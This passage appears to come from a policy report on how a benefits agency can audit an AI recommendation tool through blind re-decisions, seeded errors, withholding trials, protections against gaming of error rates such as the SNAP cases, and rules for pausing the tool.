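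| Value of overrides | Blind re-decision of overridden claims | 200 | 1,680 hours | Officials change the tool's inputs instead of overriding it |
| Share of seeded errors caught | Officials' responses to known errors | 150 | 450 hours | Managers plant obvious errors |
| Share of wrong decisions corrected | Corrections within a year, divided by the estimated number of wrong decisions | All corrections, about 500 | 250 hours | Staff count approvals that rest on new evidence |
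| Time to a correct final decision | Case histories, combined with the error rate | All claims | 100 hours | Staff close slow claims as "withdrawn" |

The last three estimates of staff time assume three hours for each seeded error, half an hour for each correction and 100 hours of analysis. The whole plan would take 9,200 hours. At the Department of Labor's figure of 1,756 working hours a year, that is the work of 5.2 people, or about 5% of the officials' time. At the department's figure of $58.13 an hour, the plan would cost about $535,000, or $11 per decision.

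If officials are wrong in 10% of claims with the recommendation and 12% without it, the overall error rate, weighted by the size of each arm, is 10.2%, or 5,100 wrong decisions a year.

The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) offers a precedent for measuring how many errors get corrected. It includes a specimen report with two error rates for one type of refusal. The first, 11.55%, covers all wrong refusals. The second, 10.55%, leaves out those that the agency or an appeal body had corrected before the audit ended. In that example, about 9% of the wrong refusals had been corrected by then. The invented agency waits a year before counting, because appeals are slow.

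### What 400 cases in each arm can detect

With $n$ cases in each arm and an error rate of $p$, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} = 0.059,$$

or 6 percentage points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for 95% confidence, and 0.84, for 80% power. The formula treats both arms as equally variable. A more exact calculation gives a rise of 6.7 points or a fall of 5.2.

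Six points is a large rise, equal to 2,700 extra wrong decisions in 45,000 claims. The agency would detect a rise of 3 points only about a quarter of the time. Detecting 3 points reliably would take about 1,770 cases in each arm and 17 full-time reviewers. Combining four years of results would be cheaper and would give 1,600 cases in each arm, but it works only if the tool and the way officials use it stay much the same.

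### Reporting results for small groups

The uncertainty is much larger for a small group of claimants. The table shows what the agency might find in its 400 reviewed claims.

| Group's share of claims | Claims reviewed | Errors | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 40 | 10% | 7–13% |
| One half | 200 | 20 | 10% | 7–15% |
| One tenth | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4–23% |
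| One fiftieth | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 2–47% |

The usual margin-of-error formula is also unreliable when errors are few. The specimen report gives an error rate of 0.76% for another type of refusal, based on one error in 131 cases. Its margin of 1.48 points puts the lower end of the interval below zero. A method designed for small counts, such as the Wilson interval used in the table above, gives a range from about 0.1% to 4%.

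The agency should publish group results even when groups are small, with the number of cases and the interval beside each rate. If it leaves them out, a serious problem in one group could go unnoticed for years. Where the interval is wide, the agency should write "too few cases to tell" rather than "no difference found", which sounds reassuring.

The agency can also narrow the interval. For a group that makes up a tenth of claims, combining three years of reviews would give 120 cases and a margin of about 5 points. Reviewing an extra 100 of the group's claims would give about the same margin in one year and take 840 hours of staff time. Agreement, appeal and processing-time figures cover every claim, so a gap between groups in any of them can help the agency decide which groups' claims to review further.

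### A year in which the usual figures improved

The agency should keep its adoption metrics for another reason too: they can reveal a sudden change within weeks, long before reviewers finish a sample. But it should publish each one beside an indicator that helps readers to interpret it. Suppose that it does so for two years:

| Adoption metric | Year 1 | Year 2 | Indicator beside it | Year 1 | Year 2 |
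|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 91% | 96% | Seeded errors caught | 50% | 28% |
| Appeal rate | 5% | 4% | Wrong decisions corrected | 10% | 5% |
| Average time to first decision | 40 days | 31 days | Claimants with a correct final decision within six months | 87% | 83% |

The overall error rate rose from 10.2% to 16.4%, or from 5,100 wrong decisions to 8,200, although the left half of the table looks like a success. The six-month figure also fell. More claimants had a final decision by then (99%, up from 97%), but fewer of those decisions were right.

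Where officials saw the recommendation, their error rate rose from 10% in the first year to 17% in the second. Where they did not see it, the rate was 12% in the first year and 11% in the second, so harder claims do not explain the rise. Showing the recommendation reduced errors by 2 points in the first year, with a margin of 4.3, and increased them by 6 points in the second, with a margin of 4.8.

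The 400 reviewed claims in which officials saw the recommendation show where the extra errors came from.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong | 60 | 76 |
| Tool's errors that officials corrected | 28 | 12 |
| New errors that officials introduced | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 68 |

The tool got worse, but most of the increase in wrong decisions came from officials correcting fewer of its errors. If they had still corrected 47% of them, they would have caught about 35 of the 76, and wrong decisions would have risen by only 9. They caught 12, which added another 23 wrong decisions. Officials also introduced 4 fewer errors of their own, so the total increase was 28.

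Officials also caught a much smaller share of seeded errors, 19 of 38 from January to March but only 23 of 112 after that. The seeded errors were of the same kinds and difficulty as the year before, so the decline probably didn't happen just because the tool's new errors were harder to spot. In April, managers cut the time allowed for each claim by a quarter and moved some officials to other work. Case logs show that officials overran the new limit when they had no recommendation but kept to it when they had one. Lack of time is therefore the most likely cause. The agency could test this by restoring the old allowance in randomly chosen teams.

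Restricting overrides would be the wrong response. Officials overrode the system less than half as often in the second year as in the first, but their overrides were almost as accurate. They were right in 75% of the overrides that reviewers checked, down from 78%, so the override value fell only slightly, from +56 to +50.

Two other problems need separate fixes. Reviewers' notes show that most of the tool's additional errors came from misreading a new medical form. In June, the agency also began sending refusal letters drafted by the tool, which no longer told claimants what evidence was missing, and appeals then fell. The agency corrected 510 wrong decisions from the first year and 410 from the second. That left about 4,600 people with a wrong decision from the first year and 7,800 from the second.

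### Goodhart's law

Once an agency's managers depend on these indicators, they have a reason to distort them. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, traces this observation to the social scientist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart. It is now called Goodhart's law and is usually given in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure may track quality well while nobody has a reason to change it, but people who gain from a better figure will look for the easiest way to get one.

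This has happened to an error rate that came from random samples. US states decide who qualifies for SNAP, the federal food aid programme, and review samples of their own decisions. The federal government used to pay bonuses to states with low or improving error rates. According to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia hired a consultant in 2010 whose methods called for reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they could not, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Reviewers objected, but a manager pressured them into using these methods. Virginia won bonuses three years in a row.

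Wisconsin admitted to practices similar to Virginia's, according to the Department of Justice. Eight states reported error rates of 1.16% or less in fiscal year 2014, and Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* found that seven of them had been clients of the same consultant. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, suspended its annual error-rate reporting after identifying the problem, so for a time even states that had reported honestly had no published rate.

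Almost 11% of SNAP payments contain errors, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026). *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that states with high error rates must pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. This gives states a strong incentive to make fewer errors, but an equally strong one to record fewer of the errors they make.

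### Defences against gaming

An outside body should draw the samples. In the unemployment programme, the federal government gives states the sampling software and a random starting number for each weekly sample, according to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*.

That would not have stopped Virginia's reviewers, who dropped cases after they had been selected. If the invented agency's reviewers dropped 20 of the 40 claims in which they found errors, its reported error rate would fall from 10% to 5.3%. The outside body should therefore keep the list of selected cases, publish how many have no result, and have its own reviewers re-decide some of those that do. The Department of Labor adds a footnote to a state's results if more than 2% of cases are unfinished. If no more than 2% are unfinished, the true error rate in the sample can be at most about 2 points above the reported one.

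The agency also needs to set its definitions in advance. The UK government met its 2020 target of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day partly by changing what counted as a test, according to the Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services*. A benefits agency could likewise meet a target by changing what counts as an error. It must decide, for example, how to count a refusal that was right but cited the wrong rule. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* codes such refusals separately from wrong ones.

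Manheim recommends imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it, and the last column of the plan is there for that purpose. He also suggests combining measures that pull against each other. For example, an official who objected to everything would raise the share of seeded errors caught but sharply lower the value of overrides. Secrecy also helps but can damage trust, so the agency can publish its sampling method and keep the selected cases secret until officials have decided them.

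Manheim also suggests setting a minimum standard instead of rewarding ever-better figures. But even a limit can become a target, and he cites airlines that schedule crews close to the maximum legal hours. So nobody's bonus should depend on staying just inside the limits that would pause the tool.

### Results that would pause the tool

The agency should name these results before it has any data, when nobody yet knows whose project they would stop. The invented agency might adopt four rules:

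| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The error rate is higher with the recommendation than without it, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Stop showing the recommendation |
| Officials catch fewer than 40% of seeded errors in any half-year | Restore the time per claim, and stop showing the recommendation if the rate has not recovered in three months |
| Reviewers find a repeated fault in one type of claim | Stop showing the recommendation for those claims at once, and recheck earlier ones |
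| Claimants are not getting notice, reasons or a chance to respond | Stop using the tool in the affected claims until this is fixed, whatever the error rate |

The last rule follows Ahn's (2026) argument that good performance should not be able to offset a breach of minimum rights. The argument comes from *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, a conceptual paper without experimental results. Ahn also proposes that an accountable person must authorise a restart. Here, that person should be someone who is not responsible for the agency's speed targets, and they should publish their reasons.

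In the invented second year, the seeded errors would have given the earliest warning. Officials caught 27 of the 75 (36%) in the first half of the year, so the second rule would have applied at the end of June. The annual comparison of error rates would have triggered the first rule only after December.

Checking that comparison every quarter would give results sooner but cause more false alarms. If the tool had no effect, four checks at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one statistically significant difference about 13% of the time. The agency should therefore use a stricter threshold for the early checks.

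The agency can keep deciding claims during a pause. Officials already decide 5,000 claims a year without the recommendation, so the agency knows how long those claims take and how often officials get them wrong.

### A version for a small agency

An agency with four officials and 2,000 decisions a year would not have enough staff time for this plan. It could start with a random sample of 100 decisions. One reviewer would decide each case blind, and a second would do so only if the first disagreed with the official. If each reading took 4.2 hours and the first reviewer disagreed in 18 cases, the work would take about 500 hours, or 7% of the officials' time. Reviewers from a neighbouring agency would be more independent, and the two agencies could exchange cases.

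A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is still enough to detect a large rise in the error rate. The agency could decide to pause the tool if reviewers found 17 or more errors in the sample. It would then pause the tool by chance about 2% of the time if the true error rate were 10%, and about 81% of the time if the rate had doubled to 20%.

The agency could plant errors in copies of closed files for use in training sessions, and record the reason for every successful appeal. A withholding trial at this agency alone would be too small, but five agencies with the same tool could each review 80 cases per arm and combine the results to reach 400 per arm.

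### Does this ask more of AI than of people?

Many agencies were never asked for such evidence when officials decided claims alone, and it would be unfair to blame a tool for errors that officials were already making but nobody had counted. The plan therefore applies the same standard to 400 claims that officials decide without the tool's recommendation. If officials were wrong in 20% of those claims and only 10% of the claims they decided with the recommendation, the results would be a strong argument for the tool.

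US states already audit ordinary decisions. They have had to check random samples of unemployment payments since 1987 and of refusals since 2001, according to the Department of Labor's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request; Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program* (2024). The average state investigates 907 cases a year, close to the 1,000 that the invented agency would re-decide. In the year to June 2023, investigators found errors in 3,751 of 23,311 payments, or 16%, although these errors included mistakes by claimants and employers.

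The objection is stronger against the three indicators that exist only because of the tool: the effect of showing the recommendation, the value of overrides and the share of seeded errors caught. They account for 5,490 of the 9,200 hours. At least some of that time is justified, because a tool that misreads a medical form can affect every claim that includes the form, while an official who misreads it affects at most the 500 or so claims he or she decides in a year. If the tool performs well for several years, the agency could reduce these samples, but it should increase them again whenever the supplier changes the model.
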